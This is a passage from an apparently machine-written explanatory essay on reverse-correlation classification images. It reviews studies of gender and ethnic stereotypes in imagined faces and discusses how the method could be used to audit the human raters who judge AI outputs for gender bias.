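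| Number of faces seen | 2.31 | 2.64 | 1.22 | 0.80 |

Judges preferred the images from the larger sets in every comparison. InfoVal was higher for those images only when the number of trials was equal, and higher for images from the pairs when the number of faces was equal. When the time spent was equal, which is probably the comparison that matters most to someone paying raters by the hour, infoVal did not differ significantly. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that infoVal may have picked up most of its signal from one part of the face, such as the jaw, while the judges were looking at another, such as the eyes.

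Sets of 12 faces worked about as well as sets of 20, so there is little reason to use the larger set. A set of 12 also contains six unrelated noise patterns, so the choices could reveal an either-or rule, which pairs of faces with opposite noise hide. But the researchers tested only one category, which they chose because Americans were likely to picture it similarly. According to the documentation for rcisignal, a newer R package that supports this task, no one has checked whether 1.96 is the right threshold for it.

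### When raters disagree

A further weakness, which better statistics can't fix, is that a group image represents the group only if its producers have roughly the same thing in mind. Suppose 25 raters picture an engineer with a masculine face and 25 have exactly the opposite template. Even if each rater is perfectly consistent, the two halves cancel out and the signal in the group average tends towards zero. With 30 on one side and 20 on the other, the remaining signal is (30 − 20)/50, or a fifth of what a unanimous group would produce.

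The next table applies this to the previous section's worked example, with 300 choices per rater, sine-wave noise and new noise patterns for each rater. The match is again the cosine between the average and the masculine template.

| Masculine template / opposite | Signal left | Match with the masculine template |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 0 | 100% | 0.73 |
| 40 / 10 | 60% | 0.54 |
| 30 / 20 | 20% | 0.21 |
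| 25 / 25 | 0% | 0 |

Two raters who agree would produce a match of 0.21, so the auditor has gotten only as much evidence from 50 people as from two. The finished picture wouldn't reveal this, because after magnification it would look like a noisy, slightly masculine face. Ten raters with the masculine template and 40 with no template would also leave a fifth of the signal, although that is a very different workforce.

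Whether the cancellation matters depends on how a developer uses the ratings. Across thousands of training comparisons, equal and opposite preferences would also largely cancel, so a blank group image might be a fair guide to what a reward model learns. But if an evaluation uses three raters per item, and all 50 raters have one template or the other, every panel has a majority on one side, and an item's result depends on which raters were assigned to it.

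The individual images can reveal the two camps. In Brinkman and colleagues' experiment, 75 producers pictured men and 76 pictured women. The researchers measured how much the images differed from one another and had a computer arrange them on a flat map, without using the instructions each person had received. The images of men and women formed two clusters, which were most clearly separated among images with high infoVals. An auditor could draw the same kind of map for a single question about engineers, and two clusters would be a reason not to trust the group image.

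### Judging one rater and judging a workforce

Suppose an auditor tests 50 raters with 300 pairs each to find out which of them have a consistent picture of an engineer. If all 50 clicked at random, about two would score above 1.96, and there would be a roughly 90% chance that at least one did. Raising the threshold to 3 would cut the false-alarm rate to under 1% per rater. In Brinkman and colleagues' simulations, it would also cut the detection rate for half-random producers who used the whole picture from 78.5% to 53.8%. On this evidence, 300 trials are too few to accuse an individual rater of holding a stereotype.

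A more targeted test would need fewer trials. The auditor could take a male-minus-female noise pattern from a separate group of producers, use it to score every picture for masculinity, and count how often a rater asked about engineers chose the more masculine picture of the pair. If the rater is as consistent as the one in the worked example, and the cosine between their engineer template and the male-minus-female pattern is only 0.3, we would expect them to choose the more masculine face in about 170 of 300 pairs. Someone guessing at random would choose it at least 170 times in about 1% of such tests. However, this test can find only what the auditor thought to look for.

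Weak individual scores are less of a problem when testing a whole workforce. If every rater answered at random three quarters of the time, about nine of the 50 would score above 1.96 after 300 trials, based on the simulations, compared with two if they all clicked at random throughout. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce nine or more, though the auditor couldn't tell which of the nine were genuine. The average score can also show whether a group is responding to the images. Schmitz and colleagues' 100 producers in the pairs task had a mean infoVal of 1.22 after about ten minutes, well below the threshold for a single image, but the standard error was only about 0.19, so the group as a whole was clearly not clicking at random.

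To find out whether the raters share a template, the auditor can compare each rater's image with the average of everyone else's. In the worked example, if all 50 have the same template, the expected correlation is about 0.11, and chance moves it by only about 0.016 in either direction. The comparison can therefore detect a shared template even when most individual images look like static. The rcisignal package has a related check for whether the group's pattern reappears in a different half of the producers. It can also compute an infoVal for the group image, but according to its guide, researchers should report that score as exploratory because nobody has validated it on faces.

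## What classification images have shown about gender

Psychologists have asked students and crowd workers to pick out men, women, scientists, teachers and a "typical person", and most of the resulting images look stereotyped in some way. An auditor building on these results has to work out whether each one comes from a mental picture most people share, differences between individuals, or the base face and the averaging.

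### Angry men and happy women

Brooks, Stolier and Freeman (2018) found in *Stereotypes Bias Visual Prototypes for Sex and Emotion Categories* that people asked only about gender can also reveal what they associate with it. One group of workers on Mechanical Turk chose the more male-looking of two noisy faces in 200 pairs and the more female-looking in another 200. A second group did the same for anger and happiness. Each worker's two images came from separate sets of choices, so the female face wasn't simply the male one with light and dark swapped.

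Judges then scored every individual image on seven-point scales. In all three studies, they rated the male images as angrier than the female ones, and the angry images as more male than the happy ones. The table gives each difference in scale points.

| Study | Producers | Base face | Male images angrier by | Angry images more male by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | Mixed average | 0.72 | 0.79 |
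| 2 | 148 | Mixed average | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 150 | Average man, neutral expression | 0.67 | 1.58 |

Brooks and colleagues also report the differences as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by a standard deviation. Their values run from 0.3 to 1.8, and values above 0.8 usually count as large. But they used the standard deviation among judges, so a large d means that the judges agreed about the images. Some producers may still have had no such association.

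Some of the overlap may come from anatomy. A lowered brow can make a face look both angrier and more male, so a producer with no stereotype might choose it for either question. To check this, Brooks and colleagues had the producers in the second and third studies rate how well 96 traits, such as "hostile" and "timid", fitted the stereotype of men, women, angry people and happy people. Someone who gave men and angry people similar ratings got a high stereotype score, on a scale from −2 to 2. Each extra point on this score was associated with an image that was 0.23 points more stereotypical in the second study and 0.71 in the third. Anatomy alone wouldn't explain why people with stronger associations produced more stereotyped faces.

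The 0.71 may overstate how much individuals differ. The analysis pooled each producer's two images without accounting for which category each one showed. In the third study, the angry images averaged 1.22 points to the male side of the scale's midpoint, while the happy images averaged only 0.36 points to the female side. If nearly everyone links anger with men more strongly than happiness with women, pooling the images would give a positive slope even if all the producers were alike. An auditor comparing raters should do so within a single category.

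The base face also affected the scores. With the neutral man as the base, even the female images scored slightly on the angry side of the midpoint, at 4.15 out of 7. Those scores alone might suggest that people picture women as angry. The difference between male and female images persisted when the base changed, so it is a much safer guide than either score alone.

### Scientists and teachers

*Picture a scientist* (2025) is the nearest parallel to the engineer question. In it, 20 Canadian undergraduates, four of them men, judged 300 pairs of faces for each of four words: scientist, hero, genius and person. The base face was an average of 15 men and 15 women from four ethnic groups. The researchers made one group image per word and no individual images. Then 251 judges scored the four images on ten demographic labels and 19 traits.

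The researchers concluded that people picture scientists as White, male and socially inept. The judges did rate the scientist's face as more White than the other three, but the differences were modest. Cohen's f, which compares the spread between the images' average scores with the unexplained variation, was 0.20, and 0.4 counts as large.

The faces differed much more in how male they looked, with an f of 0.48. However, in the paper's follow-up comparisons, only the "person" face differed from the others, looking less male and more female. The researchers had expected that face to be neutral. The scientist may have looked no more male than the hero or the genius.

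The scientist also came last on 18 of the 19 traits, including "competent", "smart" and "brilliant". The researchers suggest that distrust of scientists during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they ran the study, may have contributed. But university students probably don't think scientists are unintelligent. A sour expression in one picture could have lowered nearly all of the scores together, so the 18 last places are not 18 independent findings.

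The study used only four group images, so it is open to the false-positive problem that Cone and colleagues identified. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that the confidence intervals for their effect sizes exclude zero. Those intervals reflect only the variation among judges, so they do little to address the problem. The study is useful to an auditor as a source of hypotheses, but it provides only weak evidence for them.

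The evidence is more convincing for teachers because two separate studies in *Visualizing Gendered Representations of Male and Female Teachers* found the same result. Participants who were told nothing about gender produced male faces for physics teachers and female faces for language teachers. How strongly they agreed with the stereotype that men are better at science and women at languages did not consistently predict the faces they produced. This suggests that the mental image is widespread, even among people who would reject the stereotype.

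In another of the studies, the participants knew whether the teacher was a man or a woman. They gave female physics teachers more masculine faces and female language teachers more feminine ones, but the subject that male teachers taught made no difference to their faces. An auditor should therefore ask about "a female engineer" and "a male engineer" as well as "an engineer".

### The face of a typical person

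If people already picture a typical person as a man or a woman, the face they picture for an engineer is hard to interpret without knowing which. *Investigation of gender bias in the mental imagery of faces* (Kunst, Juettemeier and colleagues, 2023) tested the preregistered prediction that people would picture a typical person as a man. The 645 people who produced the images were students in China, Ghana, Norway, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States, which range from very equal to very unequal on a United Nations index of gender inequality. Each student saw the same 300 pairs of faces, made from an average of White men and women, and chose the face in each pair that looked more like a "typical person".

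Instead, Microsoft's face-recognition software labelled the great majority of the individual images as women (608 of 645, or 94%, calculated from the reported test statistic). A second version of the software compared each image with an average woman and an average man, and the images were again closer to the woman (d = 0.62). The 40 American judges rated the images from every country as more female than the noisy pictures the students had chosen from.

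Individual differences explained little of this. Hostile sexism, the belief that men should be more central to society, and the number of men the students knew did not predict the gender of their images. Female students' images looked slightly more feminine to the judges than male students' did. However, the mean infoVal was only 0.65, so noise in the individual images could hide real correlations, although the mean was still well above what random clicking would give (standard error about 0.05).

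Kunst and colleagues tested several explanations for their surprising result. The software made no mistakes on noisy pictures of a clearly male or clearly female face, and a preference for high-contrast faces didn't account for the result. They then ran a second preregistered study with 115 American students, who did 150 trials for "person", followed by 150 each for "woman" and "man". The researchers removed the base face and correlated each student's three noise patterns with one another.

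| Producers | Person with woman | Person with man | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Women | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.88 |
| Men | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Such low correlations are normal for short sessions, so the difference between the columns matters more than the size of the numbers. That difference comes almost entirely from the women. The overall correlations rise to 0.89 and 0.87 when the base face is left in, mostly because all the images then contain the same face.

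### A base that looks slightly male

The second study rules out that noise or averaging makes every face look female, since that would affect all three images alike. But the imagined person could still be neutral if the base face is a little too masculine.

The linear model treats more of a favoured feature as always better. That makes sense for "most male", but a typical face can be too masculine or too feminine. Suppose instead that a producer has a particular face p in mind and picks whichever picture is closer to it. With base b and noise n, the producer picks b + n over b − n when

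|b + n − p|² < |b − n − p|²

which simplifies to n·(p − b) > 0. The producer behaves as if the template were p − b, the difference between the imagined face and the base. If the base looks slightly male and the imagined person is exactly neutral, the producer will tend to pick the more feminine face. The researcher then magnifies the average, which can turn a slight correction into an obviously female face. The "person" image would also resemble the "woman" image more than the "man" image, as it did in the second study.

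The judges' scores fit this explanation fairly well. On a scale from 1 (definitely a man) to 11 (definitely a woman), they gave the noisy base pictures an average of 4.95, about a point to the male side of the midpoint. The "person" images scored 0.47 points higher than that if a man had produced them and 0.73 points higher if a woman had. Those averages, roughly 5.4 and 5.7, are still slightly male. Both the judges and the software rated the "person" images as more female than the base pictures, but only the software classified many of them as women.

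A direct test would repeat the task with several base faces, from clearly masculine to clearly feminine. If people imagine a neutral person, a feminine base should produce a masculine-looking image. If they imagine a woman, the image should keep shifting towards female until the base is as feminine as the face they imagine. *Picture a scientist* used a different, more ethnically mixed base and offers some support for a feminine "person". However, most of the participants who produced its images were women, and it compared the person with only three other group images.

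An auditor should have judges score the noisy base pictures before the study begins and include a "typical person" condition. If the engineer image looks neutral but the typical person image looks feminine, the engineer image leans masculine by comparison, and comparing it only with the base would miss this.

### Why words and faces can have different defaults

In language, the default person is usually a man. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) compared the contexts in which different words appear across a corpus of over 630 billion words. Judged by the company they keep, words such as "person" and "humanity" resembled words for men more closely than words for women (d = 0.47). Kunst and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the same bias in individuals. Nearly all the men asked for an example of a typical person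 named a man, as did half of the women.

Grammar can't be the whole reason. English speakers have long used "he" and "guys" for people in general, but readers also tend to take the genderless pronouns of Finnish and Turkish as male. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a review of research on gender in language, reports this finding. In the study of typical faces, however, judges rated the Turkish students' images as more female than those from Ghana, Norway, Pakistan or the United States. Speakers of a language with a male default can evidently still produce more feminine-looking faces in a picture task.

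Kunst and colleagues suggest that people may think of the concept of a person as male but of the default face as female. Feminine features may be more common in the faces people see, since large eyes are common among women and children, whereas only some adult men have beards. People also tend to see typical faces as happy and trustworthy, qualities they also associate with women. The producers may have been choosing pleasant expressions, which would make the images look more female for the reason Brooks and colleagues found. Kunst and colleagues didn't measure expression, so they couldn't test this.

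Descriptions of appearance may also make people think of women. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to use each of 316 phrases about looks to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person. On average, participants rated the phrases about a quarter of a point higher for women than for men on a seven-point scale. The researchers point out that this could be partly because the list contained too many feminine phrases.

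Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026) found the opposite pattern for abstract ideas. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, they compared about 100,000 English words and phrases and found that the more abstract ones had more masculine associations, although the correlation was modest, at about 0.17. The general idea of a person may therefore have a different gender association from a person's face.

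The kind of answer people give also matters. In *Gender bias in visual categorization*, Goh, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people photographs and asked them to name any category that fitted. Participants were more likely to categorise women by gender than men, often calling a male pedestrian a "pedestrian" and a female one a "woman". They were looking at pictures but answering in words, and they treated the man as the generic case. The teacher study has a similar asymmetry, since the subject taught changed only the women's faces.

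People asked to label a face as male or female can also default to male. Nearly 4,000 American adults labelled face-like patterns in everyday objects, such as a slice of cheese, and chose "male" about four times as often as "female", according to Science News Explores' *Americans tend to see imaginary faces as male, not female*. In *Male or Female?*, participants rated blends of real male and female faces and placed two thirds of them on the male side of the scale, although the researchers thought the particular pictures they used might partly explain this. These findings count against the idea that the default face is generally female.

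They are easier to reconcile with Kunst and colleagues' result if people call a face male until they see enough evidence that it's female. Someone with that rule would label an ambiguous face "male", but could still choose the more feminine of two faces when asked which looks more typical, because that choice doesn't require labeling either face.

An auditor who uses an AI system for the labelling could encounter a similar default. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) gave four small open-weight models pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible. When asked to describe the scene, three almost always said "person". When forced to guess, all four called at least 88% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Before using a model to score classification images, an auditor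 should test it on faces from the middle of the range, where a strong default would distort the scores most.

### Appearance, expression and competence

Reverse correlation recovers gender best when gender changes how something looks. Judges can recognise a woman's body or an angry man's face without knowing what the producer was asked. The method can also detect subtler differences in masculinity. In earlier work cited by Kunst and colleagues, people pictured feminist women with more masculine faces than women with moderate views on gender. But Lick and colleagues point out that the image shows the features people use to identify a group, which may not match their idea of its most typical member.

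Stereotypes about occupations can change the faces people imagine, as they did in several studies cited in *The many faces of compensation*. But competence and authority have no particular look, so someone who sees the finished face has to infer them from its jaw, brow or expression, and that inference brings in the judge's own stereotypes. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, for example, relied on a new group's ratings to establish that its "competent" faces looked competent.

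Suppose a group of AI raters produces a classification image of an engineer with a heavy jaw, and judges score the face as highly competent. The raters may have chosen heavy jaws only because they picture engineers as men, without considering competence at all. The high score could then come from the judges' own belief that men look competent. The auditor could check this by having the same judges score unrelated faces that vary only in masculinity. If they score the more masculine faces as more competent, the engineer's high score is weak evidence that the raters associate engineers with competence.

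It would be safer to ask the raters about competence. Judges would then only have to say how male or female each individual image looks, which is much easier to see in a face than competence.

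## Whether the image shows an implicit stereotype

Suppose people who rate AI outputs choose the face that looks more like an engineer, and judges score the resulting images as masculine. The auditor must first show that the masculinity came from the raters and that the stereotype is implicit before reporting that the raters hold an implicit stereotype.

### Traits that the task never mentions

The main argument that the image shows an implicit stereotype is that the task names a category but no trait. *Visualising mental representations* contrasts this with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words by both group and trait. Mentioning the trait may prompt an association they would not otherwise have used. In reverse correlation, if the engineer images look masculine, the producers probably brought in gender themselves.

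The best-known example is *Ethnic Out-Group Faces Are Biased in the Prejudiced Mind* (Dotsch, Wigboldus and colleagues, 2008), a study of Moroccan faces. The Dutch participants chose the more Moroccan-looking face in each pair and also took a version of the IAT. In this version, people use two keys to sort Moroccan names, pleasant words and unpleasant words as fast as they can. The names share a key with the pleasant words in one round and with the unpleasant words in another. Researchers infer prejudice when people are slower in the round that pairs the names with pleasant words.

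Judges then scored the finished images. In the first of two studies, Dotsch and colleagues compared subgroups of producers with different levels of prejudice. In the second, they used more trials so that they could analyse each producer's image separately. A later replication, Rosická's *Reverse-Correlating Mental Representations of Romani Faces* (2018), reports that the second study had about 34 producers, 770 trials per producer, roughly 50 judges and seven-point scales. The more negative a producer's IAT score, the more criminal and less trustworthy the producer's Moroccan face looked to the judges.

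A correlation like this can't establish causation, but a 2013 experiment by Dotsch, Wigboldus and van Knippenberg comes closer. Participants learned about an invented "Group X", whose members behaved in trustworthy ways in one condition and criminal ways in the other. Everyone saw the same faces alongside these descriptions. When participants later chose the faces that looked more like a typical member of Group X, the images from the "criminal" condition looked more criminal. What people know about a group's behaviour can therefore change the face they picture. But these participants had read about the behaviour shortly before and could presumably have described it, so their association was hardly hidden.

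### Weaker results in later studies

Rosická repeated the second Moroccan study with 34 Czech producers, mostly students, who picked the more Romani-looking face in 500 pairs. Then 91 judges scored each resulting image from 0 to 8 for intelligence and criminality. Judges rated the images from producers with more negative IAT scores as significantly less intelligent, but the link between IAT scores and criminality ratings was not significant.

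The two effects were almost the same size, at 0.59 and 0.60 points for each point on the IAT, so the study gives little reason to think that prejudice affected one trait more than the other. Both effects were also small, because the IAT scores had a standard deviation of 0.37, and a typical difference between two producers therefore corresponded to a difference of only about 0.2 points in how their images looked. Rosická suspects that the original study overestimated its effect because its analysis ignored chance differences between images.

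A larger study found no link with IAT scores. Hutchings, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens*, showed 217 Californian students 400 pairs of faces. About half the students chose the face in each pair that looked more like an immigrant, and the others chose the one that looked more like a natural-born US citizen. Judges rated the resulting immigrant images as less competent than the citizen images (4.16 compared with 4.49 out of 7) and less trustworthy (3.52 compared with 3.81). But when students' IAT scores differed by one standard deviation, the ratings of their immigrant images differed on average by only 0.01 points on either trait, with a standard error of 0.04.

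The students had also rated their feelings towards immigrants at about 79 on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 99 (very warm). Yet as a group they produced unflattering faces. A student's rating also didn't reliably predict how the faces that student produced would look. In a second experiment, students with warmer feelings produced slightly more trustworthy-looking immigrant faces, but this was the only significant result among six such tests.

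Hutchings and colleagues argue that Dotsch and colleagues may have exaggerated the role of prejudice by averaging images within high-prejudice and low-prejudice groups of producers. That criticism is fair for the first 2008 study, but the second used individual images. Hutchings and colleagues also acknowledge that a real link could be hard to detect when both measures are unreliable. For example, if the true correlation were 0.4 and half of the variation in each measure were noise, the observed correlation would average 0.2, and a study with about 100 immigrant images would detect it only about half the time.

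An auditor could reasonably say that a group of raters tends to picture engineers as men, but this evidence doesn't support using an individual rater's image to estimate how prejudiced that person is.

### Would people say the same thing if asked?

Reverse correlation guarantees only that the researcher didn't ask about the trait. The producer may know that they are choosing masculine faces and be willing to say so. Researchers often call the method an implicit measure. Shakil (2025), a doctoral thesis that used it to study religious stereotypes, describes implicit measures as tapping attitudes "without an individual's conscious awareness", but the procedure doesn't ensure that the producer is unaware.

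In 2023, Axt, Siemers and colleagues (*The Mind’s “Aye”?*) reviewed the published research on social groups to see how often a direct question would have been enough. They found 32 suitable studies containing 148 analyses and turned each analysis into survey questions. For example, one study had found that judges saw more warmth in a nursery teacher's image than in a manager's, so Axt and colleagues asked people how warm nursery teachers and managers are. In total, 3,441 people answered the questions.

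Survey answers led to the same conclusion as the images in 82 of the 148 analyses, or 55%. Only 13% of the original papers had included a comparable direct question, so many researchers had used hundreds of noisy faces without checking whether a survey would be enough. According to the paper's counts, the images had shown no difference between groups in 21 cases, and the survey also showed none in only 9 of them.

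The sizes of the effects were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.10). Axt and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. About 91% of the original studies used group images, which can inflate effects. About 85% of the original results were significant, which may mean that nonsignificant results went unpublished. The surveys also used different people from the original studies, often several years later. Leaving out two unusual papers, one on atheists and one on infectious people, raised the correlation to about 0.2.

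Axt and colleagues also caution that 55% is not a general estimate of how often a survey can replace the pictures. The other 45% of findings were not necessarily implicit, because some of the original results may have been false positives and attitudes may have changed since. An auditor also can't infer from the correlation of −0.06 whether a rater with a more masculine engineer image would give more stereotyped answers, because it compares results across studies. They recommend that future studies give both tasks to the same people.

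If reverse correlation reveals what people are reluctant to admit, the two methods should disagree most on embarrassing topics. To test this, Axt and colleagues asked new participants how offensive it would be to admit to each belief, and asked others how surprising each finding was. The methods disagreed more often on the offensive beliefs, but this pattern was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers accounted for surprise. The methods were still much more likely to agree on unsurprising findings. Offensive findings also tended to be surprising, so the analysis can't completely separate the two explanations.

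Raters who believe that engineers are usually men would probably say so if asked directly, since that belief would surprise almost nobody. Reverse correlation would be more useful for stereotypes that raters can't easily put into words or that they deny when asked.

The two methods can also disagree because people distinguish appearance from character. In a 2018 study, judges rated the image of a religious person as more trustworthy than that of an atheist. But people rated atheists as more trustworthy when Axt and colleagues asked them directly. In a small follow-up survey, 76% of 54 people agreed that religious people may look kind or trustworthy but often aren't, so both results could be accurate. Similarly, a rater may think that engineers look like men without thinking that women are worse engineers.

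### Four explanations for a masculine engineer

Raters with different ideas could produce the same masculine image, and those ideas would have different consequences for an AI system. The table gives a simple follow-up question for each idea.

| What the image may reflect | What the rater may think | A question to ask the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Features that tell groups apart | An engineer is more likely to be a man | What share of engineers are women? |
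| A typical member | The engineer who comes to mind is a man | Describe the first engineer you think of |
| Knowledge of a stereotype | Society pictures engineers as men | What do most people imagine? |
| Belief in a stereotype | Men make better engineers | Are men or women better at this work? |

Someone who correctly believes that most engineers are men has good reason to choose masculine faces. Suppose a share *a* of men and a smaller share *b* of women are engineers, and let *q* be the chance that a particular face belongs to a man. If nothing else about the face matters, the chance that it belongs to an engineer is

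b + (a − b)q

This rises with *q* whenever *a* is larger than *b*, even if the gap is small. A producer who always picks the face they think is more likely to be an engineer's would therefore pick the more masculine face every time, whether they think men are slightly or overwhelmingly more likely to be engineers. In practice, a producer who sees only a slight difference would probably rely more on other features, but a very consistent image still doesn't prove that the producer holds a strong belief.

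In three experiments, *Biased Allocation of Faces to Social Categories* examined which faces people assign to stigmatised groups. Participants were too ready to label criminal-looking faces as Moroccan, especially if they were prejudiced, but did not do this with stupid-looking faces. They were also too ready to label feminine-looking faces as homosexual, but not criminal-looking ones. They thus used the features in each group's stereotype, whether good or bad, rather than linking every bad quality to a group they disliked. This makes it more likely that a masculine-looking classification image of an engineer reflects ideas about engineers in particular, but it doesn't settle whether the rater endorses those ideas.

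Knowing a stereotype may be enough to produce a stereotyped image. *Blatant dehumanization in the mind's Eye* (Petsko, Lei and colleagues, 2020) compared how people in the United States pictured "Americans" and "Arabs", first with 108 participants and then in a repeat with another 336. Dehumanising images of Arabs could be just as common among liberals, who tended to reject dehumanising statements, as among conservatives. Exploratory analyses suggested that the liberals had only limited awareness of this. These results are among the better evidence that an image can differ from what people say they believe. But the liberals may have been drawing on images familiar from their culture, whether or not they privately believed them.

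Hutchings and colleagues point out that nobody seems to have tested whether reverse correlation captures cultural or personal representations. More than three quarters of the people who produced their images were Asian or Latino, yet judges labelled the citizen images as White 68% of the time. Hutchings and colleagues propose asking some people to choose the face that society would see as an immigrant's and others to choose the one that they personally would. An auditor could give raters the same two instructions for an engineer's face. If both instructions produced the same masculine face, the auditor would still not know whether the raters shared society's view or were unable to set the familiar image aside.

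Raters may also picture someone like themselves. In a study by Imhoff and colleagues, Germans produced a "European" face that looked more German than Portuguese, and Portuguese participants produced one that looked more Portuguese than German. A later study found that the images people made of themselves and of Germans each helped predict their image of a European. If most of the raters are male engineers, some of the masculinity in their engineer image could come from this projection. To help check this, the auditor could also ask raters to produce images of themselves.

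### What the base face, the wording and the judges add

A study's design, including its choice of base face, partly determines what judges see in a classification image. In *Facial femininity and perceptions of eating disorders* (Douglas, Balas and Gordon, 2021), 28 students chose which of two noisy faces was more likely to belong to someone with an eating disorder. Each student judged 250 pairs made from an average White woman's face and 250 from an average Black woman's face. New judges then compared each student's image with its negative. They picked the "eating disorder" image as more feminine 66% of the time when the base face was Black and 49.9% of the time, about what guessing would give, when it was White.

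A researcher who used only the White face might have concluded that femininity played no part. Douglas and colleagues attribute the difference to stereotypes about race. Another possible explanation is that the White base face was already closer to how feminine the students imagined the person, leaving them less to correct. The p-values are probably too small, because the analysis treated 560 judgements of 28 pairs of images as independent.

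The wording of the question can also add content to the image. If an auditor asks for a "competent engineer", we can't assume the raters supplied the competence in the image spontaneously, though they might still have supplied masculinity that way. "Who looks like an engineer?" may make raters think of who works in the profession, whereas "Who would you trust to check a bridge?" is closer to asking who is good at the job. Hutchings and colleagues similarly expect that "illegal alien" would produce more negative faces than "undocumented immigrant".

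The judges usually hear the name of the trait, even if the producers never do. In the Moroccan study, researchers chose the word "criminal" and gave it to the judges. The more prejudiced producers may just have made faces that looked more Moroccan, which Dutch judges then associated with crime. In that case, the correlation with the IAT would depend partly on the judges' own stereotype.

To test this explanation, researchers could have the judges score how Moroccan each image looks and check whether the link between prejudice and criminality remains among faces that look equally Moroccan. *Visualising mental representations* describes a method without judges, which compares a classification image, pixel by pixel, with an image that other producers made for the trait itself. This method works better for masculinity than for criminality, because a "criminal" image would also contain those producers'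 stereotypes.

Axt and colleagues suggest asking judges to describe the images freely. Judges who say without prompting that an engineer "looks like a man" provide better evidence than judges who have just been given a scale labelled "masculine". Judges who describe the images freely may still overlook subtle features, and Rosická's results suggest that they may respond mostly to a general impression. Images that looked less intelligent to Rosická's judges also tended to look more criminal, with a correlation of −0.68.

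### A proposal about perception

Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch think the distinction between a biased image and a set of identifying features is misleading. In *Visualising mental representations*, they propose that classification images reflect the internal representations people use whenever they perceive someone. If a person's template for "Moroccan" includes criminal-looking features, that template would affect both the image they produce and how they see Moroccan people.

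They base this on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and revises the prediction when the two don't match. The brain relies more on its predictions when the sensory information is poor. In a dark living room, someone may recognise a vague shape as a couch mainly because they expect to find a couch there.

In a simple version of the theory, expectation and sensory evidence each get a weight according to their precision, meaning how little uncertainty there is about them:

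perception = (P₁ × expectation + P₂ × evidence) / (P₁ + P₂)

If P₁ and P₂ are equal, the expectation determines half of what the person perceives. If the evidence is 19 times as precise as the expectation, the expectation determines only 5%. Noisy faces are poor evidence, so even if the theory is right, the task may measure expectations when their influence is strongest. They might influence a rater much less when the image is a sharp photograph of a woman in a hard hat.

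The researchers acknowledge that their proposal "has not been formally tested". They argue that it fits the Moroccan and Group X results, since the same representation could affect both the images and the IAT scores. But a general dislike of Moroccans could also have influenced both, without the imagined face affecting perception. A convincing test would have to change the imagined face without changing people's other attitudes, then measure whether they perceive real faces differently. The proposal also concerns how people see others, so it wouldn't by itself show that a mental image affects the scores they give AI outputs.

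### Whether a rater could fake the image

Unlike participants in psychology studies, who have little at stake, raters might worry that they will lose work if their result looks biased. If they guess the test's purpose, they could probably change the result easily. In the experiment by Dotsch and Todorov, participants told to look for trustworthy or dominant faces produced images that looked that way to others. A rater who wants to seem unbiased could likewise choose the more feminine face in each pair when asked to pick the engineer.

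Faking only some of the time would also work. Suppose a rater normally chooses masculine faces but deliberately chooses feminine ones on a quarter of the trials. If both kinds of choice are equally consistent, the average signal falls by half. If the rater does this on half the trials, the masculine and feminine choices cancel out. A rater could also ignore gender and always choose the friendlier face. That would produce a clear image with a high infoVal, and the rater would pass any easy trials meant to catch careless clicking.

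It is harder to work out how to fake an IAT, since the score depends on differences in speed between rounds. Cvencek (2010) looked for patterns in people's responses that would reveal faking. Reverse correlation would benefit from a similar test. An auditor could ask volunteers to complete the task normally, then tell half of them its purpose and have them repeat it while hiding any gender bias. Comparing the two groups would show how much volunteers can change their images and whether response times or unusually feminine images of engineers reveal the attempt.

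Keeping the purpose vague would also help. Rosická told producers only that the study would visualise the face they considered typical of some group, such as a nationality, and explained the rest afterwards. An auditor could mix engineers with several other occupations to make the focus on gender less obvious. But people who work with AI may well have heard about gender bias in these systems, and some will guess the purpose. A neutral-looking engineer image could then come from raters who have no stereotype or from raters who know the stereotype well enough to avoid it.

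## Extending the method from faces to the images, voices and text that raters see

Raters usually judge sharp pictures, synthetic voices and long replies, and rarely see blurry faces overlaid with stripes. To use reverse correlation on such material, an auditor has to vary something at random, and the variations have to make sense when averaged. Researchers have found ways to do this for pictures and voices, but for text the auditor has to change the method so much that it loses one of its main advantages.

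### Random variation inside a vision system

In an early extension of the method, Vondrick and colleagues had crowd workers pick out cars in noise made by randomising a vision system's features instead of pixels. Random pixels almost never look like an object, but random features come closer because changing one feature alters many neighbouring pixels together.

The researchers also trained a classifier on a few real photographs, requiring its weights to point in roughly the same direction as the workers' template. For cars, the template raised average precision from 11.6 to 29.0 with one photograph and from 37.8 to 43.5 with five. For fire hydrants, it raised average precision from 1.7 to 7.0 with one photograph but made no difference with five.

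The workers' expectations therefore mattered most when the classifier had little other evidence. A stereotype among AI raters might likewise matter most for unusual kinds of output, for which a developer has few comparisons. This is only an analogy, because a reward model learns directly from the raters' choices and has no separate photographs to correct them.

### Sharp faces from an image generator

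An image generator turns a list of numbers, called coordinates, into a picture. Similar lists usually give similar pictures, so averaging the coordinates of several faces gives another sharp face, whereas averaging their pixels gives a blur. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) used this property to replace the usual noise. Its generator, StyleGAN2, learned to make faces by being trained against a second network, which was trained to distinguish generated pictures from real photographs.

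The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers found the coordinates of 2,484 real photographs of people with neutral expressions. Each face needed 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.
2. They averaged the coordinates of ten randomly chosen faces and added a little random noise. They repeated this to make 300 new faces.
3. Participants saw one face at a time and called it masculine, feminine or neither.
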